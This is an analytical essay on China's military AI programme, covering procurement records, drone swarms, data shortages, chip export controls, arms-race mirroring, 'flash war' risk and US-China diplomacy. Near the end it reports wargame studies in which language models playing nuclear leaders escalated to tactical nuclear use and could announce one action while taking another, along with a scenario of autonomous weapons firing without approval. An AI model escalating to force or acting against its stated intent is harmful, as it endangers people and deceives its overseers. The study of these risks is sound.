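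The two groups are also hard to separate. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force its TB-001, one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying a complete military system. The Rocket Force has flown the aircraft on reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is a success for the policy, but Tengden was hardly an outsider to the defence market, because its founder had helped design fighters at a state aircraft institute and provincial governments invested heavily in the company.

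The number of award notices from May to December also rose, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. That is an increase of 20 percent, although the study reports 16 percent. The study used a wider definition of AI and a different search method from the earlier count of 343 contracts in 2020, so the totals can't be compared to measure growth since then.

### A wish list of prototypes

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines procurement requests rather than contract awards. It draws on more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. It cites the Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power, which calls AI-aided strikes on an enemy's weak points the PLA's "core operational concept". The requests show what the PLA thinks it needs to put that concept into practice.

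Some of the requests are very specific. One was for a library of fake video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with tools for replacing the faces of people in videos. Others were for software to detect submarines in sonar data, or to work out a satellite's orbit precisely enough to track it. Several were for systems that would use news and social media to predict unrest abroad. Command is prominent among the requests, though few of the 2020 contracts were for it. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by purpose, so the growth in its share can't be calculated.

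Most budgets were small, many deadlines were only three to six months, and the researchers found no request for a major weapon. They infer that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. This is a sensible way to buy software, and it supports the *Foreign Affairs* argument that the PLA learns from failures too. But while six months is long enough to adapt a commercial product or build a demonstration model, it is too short to make a system work across several services under attack. The PLA has historically bought major weapons from state firms without open competition, so we can infer little from their absence here.

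Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate. The requests include both early announcements of an intention to buy and formal tenders, so one project can appear more than once, and the PLA does not publish every award. The study is also hard for other researchers to check. The original documents are no longer online, and the authors withheld citations to individual requests because of their sensitivity.

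### Drone swarms as a test case

Unmanned systems are a good test of the thesis because they are central to the theory, make up the largest group in the 2020 contracts and appear often in public. In the theorists' sense, many drones flying at once form a swarm only if they divide the work among themselves rather than each following a preprogrammed route.

At the September 2025 parade in Beijing, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. The parade showed that the PLA has the hardware, or at least models of it, but gave no evidence about the software. Official publicity used the word "intelligentization" broadly. According to Wang and colleagues, *People's Daily* applied it both to the unmanned weapons and to the simulations used to rehearse the parade.

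Film of aircraft in flight is better evidence, and the PLA has released footage of its GJ-11 drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter, an early version of the "mothership" that strategists describe. In January 2026, state television reported that in swarm tests at the National University of Defense Technology, one operator could control more than 200 drones, which flew in precise formation and divided up tasks such as reconnaissance of several targets. Civilian light shows fly far larger formations from one computer, so the number is less impressive than it sounds. The division of tasks matters more, if the drones worked it out themselves. However, these were researchers' tests, and Wang and colleagues' account of the report does not mention jamming, losses or an opponent.

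PLA units and institutes of the state aerospace group CASC were already buying parts for swarms in 2020, including self-organizing radio links and collision sensors. That year the ground force also spent $900,000 on "drone swarm targets". Fedasiuk and colleagues thought some limited swarm uses already appeared operational. But the contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024 still include much basic work. For example, Beijing University of Technology won a contract for a proof-of-concept prototype that would let unmanned vehicles navigate as a group, and Harbin Engineering University won one for a model to reassign tasks within an underwater swarm.

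The most ambitious item, a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles, is only a request. The distance makes this harder than the television demonstration. At 200 miles, the curvature of the Earth blocks direct radio links between a ground station and aircraft below about 6,000 metres, so commands must go through a satellite or a relay aircraft. Chinese authors in Bresnick's survey warn that relays are unreliable and satellite links slow, and that a swarm needs a more complex network than a single remote-controlled drone because its members must constantly exchange data. If the link fails, the drones have to continue autonomously or abandon the mission. The request is good evidence that the PLA understands the problem, but it does not show that anyone has solved it.

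PLA units fly drones, as the Rocket Force's reconnaissance flights show, but there is no evidence that they operate swarms. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up the decision cycle or coordinates many machines, with no concrete applications or published results. They regard swarms as under active development and add that most drones in the war in Ukraine still have human pilots and do not coordinate with each other, so the PLA is not lagging behind an established practice elsewhere.

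### What units report using

The best-documented use of AI in ordinary units is warehouse management. Wang and colleagues found reports from local army, navy and air force units that use AI this way and are moving towards fully automated depots, which would issue equipment faster and answer emergency requests. They also found many reports of AI in education and simulated training. Contracts from 2020 already included "smart warehouses" and fault-diagnosis software.

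It makes sense for the military to adopt AI in logistics first. Warehouse records are orderly, no enemy falsifies them, and Chinese factories already use similar software. A wrong prediction about spare parts also does much less harm than misidentifying a ship. But secrecy probably makes the gap between logistics and combat units look larger than it is. Chinese media cover logistics in detail they rarely give to weapons, so the lack of reports about AI in combat units is weaker evidence of its absence than it would be in a more open country.

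Wang and colleagues list the PLA's early achievements in intelligentization, most of which are preparations. In April 2024 the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force and set up an Information Support Force, which Xi made responsible for the network information system. In June 2025 that force gained an engineering university, with courses in big data, machine vision and data links. The only other item on the list is the 2025 parade. The new force and its university are serious commitments, because they create careers and budgets that will continue even if the PLA drops the slogan. They will affect how well the PLA fights only once their graduates and networks reach the units.

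### What Chinese researchers say is missing

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of the experts whose work he analysed believed the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory went further and called China's military intelligence technology "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an overstatement.

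Data was one of Chinese military writers' main worries. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military records exist only on paper, so nobody can use them to train a model. The PLA has no recent war to draw on, so it takes some of its data from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even a war would not solve the problem entirely, because confusion and deception make it hard to label what the sensors recorded. A model trained on clean exercise data may fail to recognize targets that are trying to hide.

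Testing is the other serious weakness. According to the paper, the PLA lacked standards for evaluating intelligent weapons, and nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Testing a drone on its own is also not enough if it will fight in a swarm, because faults can arise from how the machines interact. Systems destruction warfare depends on connecting equipment, but equipment that works separately may fail to work together without common standards for data and interfaces.

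These complaints should be read with some caution. Only 20 of the 59 articles had authors affiliated with the PLA, and even those authors may not know about secret work. Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, reasoning that open criticism can damage a career. This is reasonable, but a researcher who recommends more work on sensors may simply want funding for it. Bresnick also notes that the US military has many of the same problems.

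Some of the criticism is also out of date. The articles describe AI as suited only to narrow tasks with clear boundaries, which is no longer true of general-purpose models. The PLA has since asked suppliers to install models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Better models help with translation, planning and summarizing reports, but they do not supply data such as the radar signature of an American destroyer or the sound of a particular submarine.

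Wang and colleagues' review of articles from January 2024 to July 2025 suggests that the data problem persists. Researchers still lacked data recorded underwater and in complex air combat. They proposed collecting more data, generating it artificially, or designing algorithms that need less of it. Artificial data is useful only to the extent that the simulator represents the enemy accurately. However, Wang and colleagues often had only abstracts to work from and could not judge which articles mattered to the PLA.

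The later articles focus more on the people who will use the systems. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that success depends on users who ask suitable questions and know what a model cannot do. Others propose a standard curriculum and a library of worked cases, which implies that the PLA had no adequate training of this kind. The purges have made the problem worse by removing experienced commanders. Decision support systems propose assessments or plans to a commander, and weak officers are the least able to notice when these are wrong. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul nevertheless fear in *China's AI Arsenal* that the PLA will use such systems as a substitute for good officers.

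PLA writers also expect AI to create new targets. An enemy could hide a backdoor in the software or attack the computing centres and power stations it needs. The writers warn that even without an attack, users may end up in an "information cocoon", where they see only the options the software has selected. Researchers at the PLA's army research institute have developed a framework for rating how vulnerable its AI systems are.

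The *Foreign Affairs* article accepts much of this, acknowledging that state media may oversell the new systems, that the PLA lacks many of the data sets it needs, and that operating drones on a contested battlefield is much harder than building them. Its case is strongest on the pace and breadth of experimentation, which the procurement records support well. There is little public evidence outside logistics and training that the PLA is already delivering an intelligentized force. Wang and colleagues recommend watching field tests and exercises, where the PLA can collect some of the missing data and outsiders may see whether a swarm still works after it loses its link to the operator.

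## What the thesis implies for an AI race and the risk of war

Many American officials and analysts conclude from the PLA's plans that the United States must build military AI faster and deny China the advanced chips that AI needs. They argue that China believes AI will decide future wars, that it is acting on this belief, and that coming second would be damaging. The Biden administration began restricting sales of high-end chips to China in October 2022. Lee observes in *Overtaking on the Curve* that fear of the PLA's potential was enough to prompt the controls, although most Chinese and many foreign analysts seemed to think the PLA was still far from any revolutionary use of AI.

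### The case for chip controls

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a CSET article from April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick argue from procurement documents that American chips help the PLA in two ways. One is indirect. Chinese companies train models on American-designed chips, and the PLA then asks suppliers for those models. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Other requests were for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, or for use in "psychological attack".

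The PLA also asks for the chips themselves. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are under American export controls, for research on infrared and electromagnetic modelling. In July 2024 a unit wanted supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how many such chips the PLA uses, and that many requests require domestic technology.

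The PLA's direct chip purchases are a weaker argument for export controls than its reliance on models built by Chinese companies. Sixteen chips can run or adapt a model but cannot train a leading one (DeepSeek reported using 2,048 for its V3 model), and they are much easier to smuggle than thousands. Companies, not the government, build China's best models, so if controls slow the companies, they should eventually slow the PLA too.

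But training a model on American chips does not prove that China needed them to build it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, reportedly trains on Huawei's chips. Chip controls also cannot withdraw models that have already been released. The laboratory that wanted the H100s planned to use them with "DeepSeek-70B", probably the model of that size that DeepSeek built on Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. More chips would not give the PLA the combat data it lacks. McFaul and Bresnick are probably right that greater access to chips would strengthen China's military AI, but their evidence cannot show by how much.

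Takagi argues both sides of this question in the Hudson Institute's *Can China Build a World-Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence?* He calls semiconductors the Achilles heel of China's economy and expects the controls to be highly effective, but he also argues that operational concepts matter more than having the best technology, as France learned in 1940. If so, a PLA with good concepts could do a great deal with second-rate chips.

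The United States has both loosened and tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a licensing route for Nvidia's H200. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the H200 is still the best chip China can license and that Chinese orders have been few. That same week the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

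### Whether the premises support the conclusion

China's leaders certainly think AI matters, but they are more firmly committed to developing it for the military than to the forecast that it will decide wars. A government can fund AI as insurance without believing that forecast. China is also acting on its plans, although the public evidence so far shows wide experimentation rather than an intelligentized force.

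The least certain premise concerns how much a military would lose by coming second, which no war has tested. If a lead in AI compounds, as some PLA theorists expect, a small delay could be disastrous. If AI is instead a good upgrade to existing weapons, a military that is a year behind can offset the disadvantage with more missiles, better crews or stronger allies.

Even if all three premises hold, it does not follow that the United States should do everything faster. A military can lose by fielding a system that fails under jamming as well as by fielding a good one late. Chip controls are also a separate policy from haste, and to some extent an alternative to it, because if the controls work, they give the United States more time to test its own systems.

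### How an estimate hardened into a fact

Black and Darken (2024), two researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, call for more investment in AI for wargames. They write that the PLA's investment in AI "is now on par" with the Pentagon's. They cite a magazine article, Harper (2022), *China Matching Pentagon Spending on AI*, which attributes the claim to experts. The experts are Fedasiuk and colleagues, whose study of 2020 contracts produced the uncertain figure of $1.6 billion a year.

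Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that if the PLA spends between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI, its spending is "likely on par with that of the U.S. military". They warned that the two countries define AI differently, publish different amounts of information and count spending differently. The $2.7 billion figure came from an earlier estimate for 2018, which covered research but not equipment. That estimate described the figure as a ceiling and the true amount as "possibly much less".

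The comparison also depends on what counts as AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimate that the United States spent $0.8–1.3 billion on AI in 2020, plus $1.7–3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese contracts they counted include many drones, so the fairer American figure is the sum, $2.5–4.8 billion. Most of the Chinese range falls below that.

By 2024 the claim had lost its "if", its "likely" and its mention of experts, and "now" referred to contracts from 2020. Black and Darken even list the original study as their next reference, citing it for other points. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, was even less accurate, attributing the claim to "reports from China". An earlier figure spread in a similar way. According to MIT Technology Review, an American general said in a 2018 speech that China would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020, and the figure circulated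 in Washington although nobody could say where it came from. CSET's researchers then estimated that the real amount was far lower. The footnotes give no good reason to believe that the PLA spends as much as the Pentagon, though none of this proves that it spends less.

### Each side as the other's reason to hurry

Black and Darken's article also illustrates an objection to the race argument, that each military cites the other's plans as its reason to speed up. They are alarmed by two Chinese wargaming systems and use them to argue for more American software, but both systems drew on Western software. AlphaWar took its inspiration from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, and Mozi imitates a commercial wargame that the United States and many NATO countries use. The PLA's interest in intelligentization itself owes much to the American Third Offset Strategy and Project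 Maven.

The same reasoning appears in Chinese sources. Wang and colleagues quote researchers at the National University of Defense Technology who warn that AI weapons could start an arms race and make it easier for a "hegemonic country", plainly the United States, to intervene abroad. In a survey of Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Lewis Richter finds analysts who see AI in the American nuclear command system as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. They expect China to respond with more mobile missiles that can better penetrate defences. American planners would presumably see those missiles as a new threat.

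Kania also warned about arms-race dynamics, and argued in a 2018 essay that the pursuit of AI is more than an arms race. Mirroring between the two sides makes a Chinese document weaker evidence of a Chinese threat. A PLA author who writes that China must hurry may be reporting what he has read about the Pentagon, in which case an American who quotes him as independent confirmation is partly repeating American ideas. Each side's fear could still be justified, since two rivals can copy each other and both become more dangerous.

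### How a clash could become a "flash war"

The race could also make war more likely. Suppose Chinese drones are following an American unmanned ship near Taiwan. The ship's software classifies a close pass as a possible attack and jams the drones' radio links. The drones' rules treat jamming as the prelude to a strike, so they spread out and switch on their targeting radars. The ship detects the radars and fires. The machines on both sides have followed rules that a lawyer and an admiral could have approved in advance, and the exchange has taken less than a minute.

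A human captain might have recognized the close pass as bluster. Instead, leaders in Washington and Beijing learn that shots have been fired, and each hears that the other side started it. Neither government can tell whether the other ordered the attack or its software produced it, so either could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Both also have reason to act quickly, because a commander who expects systems destruction warfare may want to strike while his own sensors and networks still work.

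Writers call this a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered almost as fast. A five-second pause in trading on a Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two hostile militaries have no equivalent authority to halt the fighting, and no one can reverse losses such as a sunk ship.

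The analogy with automated trading is weaker on how far the fighting would spread. Trading programs already had permission to trade, but a flash war requires governments to let machines fire without approval. A skirmish might last seconds, but sending more ships or launching a missile campaign takes hours and involves many people who can refuse or delay. The greater danger is therefore that machines would start a war, rather than fight all of it before anyone noticed. Leaders would then have to decide whether to continue it, amid casualties and contradictory reports.

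AI could also slow a crisis down. Some of the Chinese experts in Richter's survey expect it to separate false alarms from real ones in early-warning data, giving leaders more time. Others reply that a model with few real examples to learn from, or one that an enemy has deceived, would produce false alarms itself. The experts also disagree about whether AI threatens nuclear forces directly. Some fear that drone swarms could attack missile launchers and command posts. Others point out that drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened silos and would struggle to find submarines in a vast ocean.

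### What wargames add

Nobody has observed a flash war, so researchers study simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. Its options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

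The effect of the deadline is the most relevant result, because the escalation argument depends on leaders running out of time. But there were only 21 games, with no human players for comparison, and newer models have replaced all three models tested. No government has proposed giving a language model control of nuclear weapons, either.

Lamparth and colleagues had made such a comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). In their experiment, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Both experiments are warnings that decision support systems might push a hurried staff towards force. Neither tests what happens when two sides' weapons react to each other at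 machine speed, so a flash war remains plausible but has no experimental support.

### Whether Chinese military writers see the danger

Studies seem to disagree about how much Chinese writing on military AI warns of escalation. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 academic articles, mostly by authors in the PLA or the defence industry. In almost all of the articles that discussed escalation, the authors expected AI to make it harder to control. Some feared that countries racing to deploy AI would skip proper testing, and others that autonomous weapons could push a crisis towards "infinite escalation". Takagi found many similar warnings in *PLA Daily*'s theory articles from 2023, including warnings about unintended first strikes and operations that move faster than political leaders can decide. Yet Wang and colleagues, who covered January 2024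 to July 2025, found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI and suggested that these might be blind spots.

The choice of sources explains much of the difference. The articles Bresnick reviewed, which his longer report dates to 2020–2022, were about AI and the future of war, and Takagi read theory articles, where such questions belong. Most of the 16 journals that Wang and colleagues reviewed are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Computer Engineering and Applications*. An engineer explaining how a drone can spot small targets has no reason to discuss crisis management. But Wang and colleagues also included news and commentary, so their sample should have picked up some of the debate, and it did contain the warning about an arms race.

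The three periods do not overlap, so interest may also have declined. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may not appreciate the risks, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians. Richter's survey slightly supports the last explanation. Its newest sources, from 2024 and 2025, come from civilian institutes and a university, while those it clearly identifies as military date from 2021 or earlier. Repeating Takagi's reading of *PLA Daily* for 2024 and 2025 would be a better test.

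Some Chinese military writers understand the danger, but it is less clear that their superiors act on it. According to Bresnick, official Chinese theory holds that Beijing can control crises and even profit from them, and he saw no sign that this was about to change. China cut off military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2023 it did not answer the US defense secretary's calls after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

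### China's diplomacy beside its build-up

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. The paper urged countries, especially major powers, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also warned of miscalculation and escalation. In 2022 a second Chinese paper defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, operate without any human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

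A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch does not meet this definition. Breaking Defense argues that the definition lets China claim to support a ban that would exclude nearly every autonomous weapon a military might want. The outlet also reports that China abstained when a UN resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to five, with the United States in favour.

China's record at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is mixed. It joined the United States in endorsing a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. At Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries adopted a blueprint that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that China did not sign. Thirty-five countries signed a declaration at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should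 Schedule After Beijing* (2026), but China and the United States declined. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegate used the meeting to explain his country's idea of "human-centered" military AI.

Two months after refusing the Seoul text, Xi accepted its main nuclear point in a meeting with Biden. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports a White House statement that both leaders endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The timing suggests that China had objected more to the forum or to other parts of the text than to this principle. The statement does not cover AI that processes early warnings or proposes options, so either country can use AI extensively in its nuclear command system and still comply.

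The understanding of November 2026 is broader but less firm. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, but in the same interview he limited this to "major" military actions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi did call for keeping AI under human control, but that is a more general wish. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

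As Bessent describes it, the understanding would do little to prevent a flash war. An exchange of fire between a few drones and an unmanned ship would not count as a major military operation until it had already escalated. The word "involved" could also describe a commander who wrote the machines' rules weeks earlier and never saw the target.

Critics see double-dealing, but China's calls for restraint abroad are mostly compatible with its army's purchases of parts for drone swarms. China has never offered to give up military AI, only weapons that nobody can control or stop, and PLA writers also insist that a human commander should have the last word. This is a small concession, because few armies want a weapon that they cannot switch off. China's appeal against seeking absolute advantage is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues quote a professor at a PLA university who describes the aim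 of intelligentization as "a new generational gap" between China and the armed forces of developed countries. The United States wants to keep its own lead, and it too rejected the A Coruña declaration.

The September 2026 summit in Washington produced more practical measures. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". These measures would give each government a way to ask during a flash war whether the other meant to fire, though they would not restrict any weapon. They will help only if someone in Beijing answers, which did not happen in 2023.
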